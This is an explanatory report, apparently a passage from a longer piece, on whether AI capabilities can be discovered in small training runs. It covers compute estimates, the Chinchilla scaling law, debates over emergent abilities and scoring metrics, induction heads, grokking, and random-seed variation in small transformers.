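# Can advanced AI capabilities be discovered without large-scale experiments?

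## What does it mean to discover a capability, and what counts as a large experiment?

A capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do, such as translating a letter, repairing a faulty program or proving a theorem. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than building in abilities by hand. The smallest useful training runs take under an hour on a single chip, while the largest occupy data centres for months. Researchers disagree about which of these runs matter for progress. Some think the important abilities, and the training methods that produce them, can be discovered only in runs near the largest size yet attempted. Others think cheap experiments on small models can reveal many of them.

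### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Its parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in that function. Models have from millions to over a trillion parameters. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

The training data is mostly text and computer code from the web, books and other collections. Software first splits this material into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a modern training set contains trillions of them.

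In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training program compares that prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. This repeats across the whole training set. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the answers. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

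In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program compiles or a mathematical answer is correct. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

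### The size of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Computing the model's guess takes about two, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

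For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data, the rule gives 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as about 800,000 of these runs. The rule doesn't include the additional compute used for reinforcement learning. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

The frontier models of 2026, the most capable of their day, typically took around 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than that, including reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Some developers use more. Our World in Data's highest estimate, drawn from a database maintained by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These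 estimates are rough, with error margins in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* ranging from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative entries. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure.

In this report, a small-scale experiment is a training run that uses at most a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run at the time. If a frontier run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^23, and the billion-parameter example falls well below that. The threshold rises quickly because the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes a little under five years, so a leading run from early 2022 would be close to small-scale by today's standard.

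"Large" here refers to the size of a single run, not the total cost of all runs. A developer could spend the price of a frontier run on hundreds of thousands of small runs without ever training a large model. Experiment compute is the computing a developer uses for research runs, rather than for the final training run or for serving users. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, not the final run, dominate the cost of developing a model.

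### Pretraining loss and the standard scaling law

Researchers usually compare training runs by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token in this held-out text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next, and the loss is the average of these values. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is easier to picture. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as unsure as someone choosing among seven or so equally likely tokens.

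Loss figures are comparable only when models are tested on the same text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed dataset from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on this dataset has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Comparing models from different companies is harder. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different datasets and different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores.

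Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining, so even an exact forecast of it describes only the base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Within pretraining, though, loss behaves with remarkable regularity, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that describes how it falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

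loss = E + A / parameters^a + B / tokens^b

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because a writer could have chosen any of several sensible words. The term with A is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as parameters increase. The term with B is the loss added by limited training data. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from over 400 training runs, on models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and van Duijn and colleagues list the values as E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28.

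The table shows what the formula implies, given these numbers, for the billion-parameter example, a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, and a hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP that keeps the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.89 | 2.58 |
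| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical large run | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. From the top row to the bottom, compute grows about 800,000-fold, while perplexity falls only from about 13 to about 6. The bottom row is an extrapolation far beyond the range of the original runs. The formula does not show which capabilities a model gains as its loss falls from 1.94 to 1.80.

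Developers want such a formula because they can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. They must choose its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, without testing them at full scale. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fits to decide how to divide a fixed budget between model size and data. In one of their methods, they picked nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Models that were too small did badly, and so did models that were too large, because they used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. The best sizes at the nine budgets formed a trend, which the team extended to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and nearly 200 times the largest of the nine. The trend indicated that Gopher should have been about four times smaller and trained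 on four times more data. The team trained such a model, Chinchilla, and report that it beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses the formula to show that the ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because the two exponents are nearly equal.

An earlier extrapolation had gone wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law largely to smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters. They concluded from it that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Developers who followed this advice built models that were too big for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the error to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.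 Kaplan's team had used the same schedule in short and long runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. The flaw was in how the team set up its small runs, and researchers found it only by running better ones.

### Three senses of "discover"

People who argue over whether discovery needs large experiments often mean different things by "discovery". It can mean inventing a method, such as a new network design or a new way of scoring a model's attempts, and showing that it works at some size. It can also mean observing what a method can do at full size, or predicting what a full-size model will be able to do before anyone trains it.

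In-context learning shows how much inventing, observing and predicting a capability can differ. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model continues with a fourth, without any change to its parameters. The method behind this ability was next-token prediction with a transformer, a network design from 2017, and researchers could invent it without a giant run because it worked in models a thousand times smaller than the ones that made in-context learning famous. Observing the ability took much larger models, on the usual account. Van Duijn and colleagues place its appearance in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, although weaker forms exist in far smaller ones. A developer could have used a scaling law to predict roughly what loss such a model would reach, but the law has no term for learning from examples.

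Chinchilla's improved division of compute is a contrasting case, because smaller runs supplied both the idea and a correct forecast, and the large run confirmed them. But the team had forecast which of two models would be better for a given amount of compute, not any particular new skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked of OpenAI's loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. His remark is a social media comment, not a survey of the forecasting record, but it illustrates the difference between predicting a model's loss and predicting its abilities.

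### Three answers

Some people consider large runs indispensable because of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and which results from the smaller models did not predict. If the most important abilities are emergent, an experimenter with only small models will not see them and may discard the method that would have produced them. Small runs have also misled people about methods. Lourie and colleagues describe a literature in which researchers found scaling laws unreliable in small models and concluded that they could not avoid using sizeable ones.

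Lourie and colleagues disagree with that conclusion. Their position is close to a middle view, that researchers can find ideas in small experiments but have to confirm them in large ones. Small runs generate candidates and eliminate most of them using little compute, and a large run tests the few that remain. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the unreliability of small experiments on careless choice of hyperparameters, which matters more in small models than in large ones. They propose exploring those settings thoroughly at small scale, then using simple rules to extend the results to larger scales. They also concede that numerical extrapolation compounds small errors. People who share the middle view tend to disagree about how much confirmation an idea needs and how close to the frontier that confirmation must be.

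A more radical answer is that a decisive new method could be found on modest hardware, because current systems need a new idea about how to learn rather than more computation. Scaling laws describe the methods that researchers fitted them to, and a sufficiently different method might follow another curve. Someone who holds this view can still accept that showing everything the method can do would take a large run. The claim is only about inventing the method, so it could be true even if observing and predicting capabilities still depended on scale as much as they do now.

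## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Much of the case for large runs rests on a 2022 paper. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) gathered scores from several families of language models, each with models of different sizes, and plotted them against training compute. On some tasks, all the smaller models did no better than random guessing, but a larger one did far better. The paper called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the models' abilities really jump or the jumps result from how the tasks are scored.

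### The jumps of 2022

One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did clearly better. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters, so the task alone did not determine the threshold.

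MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, with four options per question. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less got about a quarter of the questions right, which is about what random guessing would score. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did substantially better.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell that a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the problem was its design, in which the model reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a two-directional model of similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the one-directional design. Its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, used much more compute than GPT-3 and scored well above chance. The earlier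 models had therefore failed because they were too small, and the task didn't require a two-directional design.

Jumps were common, but they were far from the only pattern. Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection to which hundreds of researchers contributed, by how scores changed with scale. Two of the authors made the classification by eye. Counting the tasks in their published lists gives these totals:

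| How scores changed as models grew | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | understanding dates, converting units |
| Stayed near chance, then jumped | 67 | unscrambling words, identifying irony |
| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 | sudoku, Python programming |
| Beat chance, with no relation to scale | 27 | spelling bee, detecting dark humour |
| Got worse | 5 | recommending films, some tests of social bias |
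| No clear verdict | 8 | tasks with too few questions or incomplete results |

Assuming steady improvement would have led to wrong predictions for most of these tasks. Flat results, like those in the flat group, are also weak evidence that later models will fail. For example, language models now routinely write working Python, although developers have changed the data and training methods since 2022 as well as the scale.

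The lists hint that performance curves depended on how the test was set up as well as on scale. Five versions of a task named "simple arithmetic" are among the tasks that improved smoothly, while "modified arithmetic", which tests a closely related skill, is among those that jumped.

### The objection from scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) accepted that larger models can do more, but disputed that the change is sharp and unpredictable. They argued that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because a model can improve steadily at getting each token right while the test gives credit only for a perfect answer.

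Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each token | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

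The largest improvement in the first column, from 0.5 to 0.8, raises the score in the middle column by only 11 percentage points, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it by 25. A plot of the middle column would therefore look flat and then climb steeply. The last column, which awards partial credit, falls in proportion to the improvement in each token.

Small tests make the flat stretch look flatter than it is. On a test of 100 questions, the model with per-token accuracy of 0.5 would score zero about nine times in ten, so it would seem to lack the ability. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

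Scaling laws predict loss, which is the negative logarithm of probability. The chance p of getting a token right is therefore e^(−loss), and the chance of a perfect answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). As a result, a smooth fall in loss produces an accuracy curve that bends more sharply for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in real answers are not independent, but they found that the formula reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

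"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Scores jumped as the models grew when only perfect answers counted, but rose gradually when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. The paper also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting a network as successful only if it classified several images in a row correctly.

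"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, which measure whether the answer exactly matches the reference and whether the model's top choice among several options is right. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these scores. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

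The paper concludes only that some earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that language models may have such abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

### Sometimes only a perfect answer counts

Wei accepts the arithmetic but argues, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the jumps still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. Many tasks are like this. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid.

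In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the seemingly sudden appearance of abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. A coach who measured the height of the jumps could predict success. Barak worries that for many real tasks nobody knows what to measure in place of height, because nobody can break the task into simpler parts before a model has solved it.

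Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. It is easier to find a smooth measure once a jump has been seen than to choose one beforehand.

This reply works for someone who wants to know what a model can do for its users, but it gives less support to the claim that small experiments reveal nothing about the skills of larger models. If every part of a skill improves steadily, a small model contains information about that skill, whether or not researchers have learned how to extract it.

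### Jumps that survive a smoother score

A second reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2022 by re-scoring three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give credit for partly correct text, and the jumps remained. They also found that the loss on the correct answers for six tasks improved even in small models that scored no better than chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. On the multiple-choice tasks, however, the loss on the wrong options initially improved too, so the models were getting better at predicting what an answer looks like but not at picking the right one. Accuracy rose only at the scale where the two losses diverged.

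The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of model size.

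On eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense inference, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. (This figure is not comparable with the Chinchilla losses given earlier, which come from different text.) The team also trained 28 smaller runs from scratch, each using at most about 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the six-times rule. A researcher with only these runs would have seen steady progress on the first eight benchmarks but scores close to chance on the other four.

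Du and colleagues then re-scored the two exams with two smoother measures, the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps in LaMDA's performance disappear. The threshold remained under both measures, although the Brier score improved somewhat before it.

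That early improvement can be misleading. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Moving from the first pattern to the second halves the score, even though neither depends on the content of the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that a similar change explains the smooth LaMDA curves, where by their estimate only the largest model beat an even spread. That part of their argument is weaker, because they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had adjusted the scores for the number of options.

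Their results are also compatible with the scoring explanation. They applied the smoother measures only to the exams. The word problems take several steps and give credit only for the right final answer, so steady progress on them can look like a jump. Even on the exams, scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Extrapolation still fails, because the flat part of the curve gives no sign of where it will end.

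The cause of the threshold is uncertain. The multiple-choice format alone cannot explain it, since scores on RACE, a reading test with the same format, improve smoothly. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are harder and require broader knowledge.

### Later findings, and scores that fall

Later work has mostly supported a mixed account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It reports that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal workings during a single training run. Lourie and colleagues likewise judge that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adds that chance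 differences between training runs can determine whether a curve looks smooth or sudden.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that small transformers also change abruptly, with sudden shifts appearing at the same moment in several continuous measures, such as the length and variety of the words they produce.

Averaging can also create jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a benchmark which mixes easy and hard questions can appear to have a threshold even when scores on each group change more smoothly. It recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different scoring method, prompt or group of questions. Some disputes are about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call an ability emergent just because nobody trained the model for it, and such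 an ability could develop gradually.

When scores fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling, the scoring method is harder to blame. A well-known example is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Wei and colleagues note that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. This makes sense because the models are trained to predict what people write, and a better predictor can also be better at reproducing common mistakes. On a multiple-choice version, the smaller Gopher models scored at chance, while the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 per cent above chance. Because the formats differ, the two results do not form a single curve.

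In U-shaped scaling, scores fall over several model sizes and then rise. Wei cites such curves as his best evidence, and doubts that any other scoring method would make them look smooth or predictable. His doubt is reasonable, because exact-match scoring can distort a steady improvement but cannot turn it into a decline. Something in the models' behaviour must get worse first, perhaps because medium-sized models learn a shortcut that larger ones learn to avoid. A researcher who saw only the falling part of the curve would wrongly predict that scores would keep falling.

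*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from two earlier projects and found that sudden improvements, reversals and curves with no trend were all common. The pattern could change with the training text, the text used to measure loss or the task. These findings describe current practice, and better measurement may make some of these curves regular.

### What each explanation means for small experiments

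Each explanation may be right for different tasks. Scoring explains the results on arithmetic with long exact answers well, while a loss threshold better fits the exam results. The explanations have different consequences for someone who can afford only small runs.

If a jump comes from the way answers are scored, improvement can already be measured in small models. An experimenter who gives partial credit and uses enough questions can compare two training methods long before either produces many perfect answers. Predicting the final score is harder, because all-or-nothing scoring turns small errors in predicted per-token accuracy into large errors in the predicted score. For an answer of 100 tokens, per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives 37 per cent perfect answers, and 0.995 gives 61 per cent. Forecasters have to allow for that sensitivity and choose the right task beforehand.

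If an ability is truly absent below some scale, changing how a test is scored won't reveal it, and a small experiment can lead researchers to reject a good method. Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, is close to such a case. Wei and colleagues report that it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at about 68 billion. A team limited to the smaller models might well have dropped the idea. But other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version also beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, though both were trained with more compute. The scale at which an ability first appears is therefore an upper limit on the scale it requires, and researchers might have been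 able to find it with a smaller run.

Small experiments are still useful despite loss thresholds, but their role is narrower. Training a small model for longer to reach a threshold does not save compute. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 40 trillion tokens and nearly three times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss. With a fixed method and dataset, a loss threshold therefore implies a minimum amount of compute.

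A better method can lower that minimum, and researchers can look for one by measuring loss in small models, which changes even when exam scores do not. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have equal capabilities, even when their designs differ. If an improvement in loss holds at larger scale, a smaller budget should be enough to reach the threshold. Researchers would still not know which abilities appear past the threshold, and Du and colleagues caution that new thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales.

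## What happens during training when a new ability forms?

Comparing finished models of different sizes can show that one has an ability and another lacks it, but not how the ability formed. Researchers can learn more by saving copies of a single model as it trains and testing each copy. They often find that a skill appears within a short stretch of training, even though the overall loss falls smoothly. Most of this work uses models far smaller than frontier models, some small enough to train on one chip in a few hours.

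### How many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Pretraining loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it can hide sudden changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most useful skills first.

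To see why the total looks smooth, rank the skills by how often the text calls for them. Suppose that the skill at rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is some positive number. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors wherever the text calls for a rarer one. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer skills gives:

loss above the floor ∝ 1/n^α

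This is a power law, like the terms in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, and loss falls as a power of parameter count with exponent α. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rare skills require much more text, and the exponent for data is only α/(1+α).

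Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.34 for parameters. From that, the quanta model predicts an exponent of about 0.25 for data, fairly close to their fitted value of 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates the corresponding exponent for training steps. Even so, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for language models that train repeatedly on limited text.

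Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input had 100 bits and a label that identified the subtask. The network had to work out whether the sum of three bits, chosen at random for each subtask, was odd or even. By the paper's formula, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. On each subtask, the error stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The overall loss still fell smoothly, because the drops came at different times and most had little effect on the total. For example, mastering the hundredth most common subtask removes only about 0.05% of the original loss.

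Real language fits the quanta model less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. The quanta model can explain this if most tokens draw on several skills at once, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

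If the model is right, how rare a skill is in the training text largely determines how late it appears. A developer could then enable a smaller model to learn a rare skill by adding more examples of it to the data.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change inside language models involves copying. A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information from those with the highest weights.

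Suppose the text so far is "K 7 Q 3 K". A sensible guess for the next token is 7, because 7 followed K the last time. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess together:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the 7 now carries the information "comes after K".
2. At the final K, a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to tokens that carry "comes after K", which picks out the 7.
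3. The later head copies the 7 forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. The procedure works for any two tokens, even if they never appeared together in training, so it is a general rule rather than a memory of specific pairs.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which is a broader definition than learning a task from worked examples. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference in prediction rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, in models of many sizes. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss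 curve, which is unusual. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the model design so that a head could use information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The team also removed induction heads from small trained models, and those built only from attention layers lost almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is correlational, because the team did no removal experiments on them and had as few as 15 saved copies of each. Another mechanism that forms at the same time might produce some of the in-context learning in these models.

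*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later reduced the problem to a model that 19 numbers can describe. Three of them grew large during training, and together they made up an induction head. Training only those three gave almost the same loss curve.

Induction heads therefore give two-layer models a basic form of the in-context learning usually associated with very large models. But researchers first noticed the ability in large models, then worked out the mechanism in small ones.

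The timing of the change also varies a little by chance. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The head that records the previous token formed about 975 steps earlier, and its timing closely predicted when induction would appear. Howe is an independent researcher who worked alone and used an artificial language. In a second language, where recording the previous token was useful for other reasons, the same warning sign appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from developing induction.

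### Grokking

Induction heads cause a sudden drop in training loss. In grokking, by contrast, the model already fits its training data when it suddenly becomes able to handle new cases. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters.

One task Power and colleagues used was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained the model on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the model, so it could not rely on digits or size.

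The model answered nearly all the training equations correctly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little progress on the unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on them became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Someone who stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the model could memorise the table but not learn division.

The delay depended heavily on the setup. For the million-step run, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to emphasise how late generalisation can come. On another task, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of that task's table, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together.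 On a more complicated operation, the model never generalised within the training budget, even with 95 per cent of the table.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in models of images, language and molecules, then eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Models can therefore learn without grokking, and its occurrence does not show that frontier models acquire skills the same way.

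Still, the discovery needed very little hardware. By the six-times rule, the million-step run used roughly 6 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a ten-billionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. It did take patience, because the important variable was the length of training, not the size of the model.

### Small models that succeed by chance

Most plots of ability against scale show one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and found that the results often split into two groups.

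In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew wider or deeper, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably see that switch and conclude that the ability had appeared at a particular scale, although some smaller models already had it.

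The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so the split is not just a result of all-or-nothing scoring.

Some models were too small to learn a skill with any random seed. On a counting task, one-layer models did almost perfectly on sequences of the lengths they had trained on, but none of the seeds produced a model that could handle longer ones, however wide the model was. On addition, successful runs also appeared suddenly once models reached a certain width or depth. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for a skill, and it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

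Larger models were not always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, widening a four-layer model lowered the success rate over part of the range before raising it again. The average score therefore fell and then rose, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some U-shaped curves in larger language models might have a similar cause.

Testing this on real language models is expensive. As a shortcut, Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final attention layer and output layer, and continued training it on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, one group of models scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format, while the other scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model three times larger reached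 that level consistently on the same mixture. Giving the smaller model more MMLU questions had a similar effect, which is consistent with the quanta model.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the work on addition because all the runs started from the same pretrained model, and the split was largely between models that had relearned the answer format and models that had not. But it does show that, near a threshold, models with similar overall loss can differ in whether they have a skill, a difference that loss curves can miss. Across the 80 seeds, the distribution of ordinary language-modelling loss had a single smooth peak, while performance on MMLU split into groups.

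### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) connects these chance results with the internal changes that Olsson and colleagues described. The study examined ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). The largest of these runs took only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

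In one test, the prompt contained a string of digits, followed by the same string without its last digit, and the model had to supply the missing digit. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this by the end of training. At smaller sizes, only some runs learned it. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied widely between seeds. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar patterns in three other tests: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

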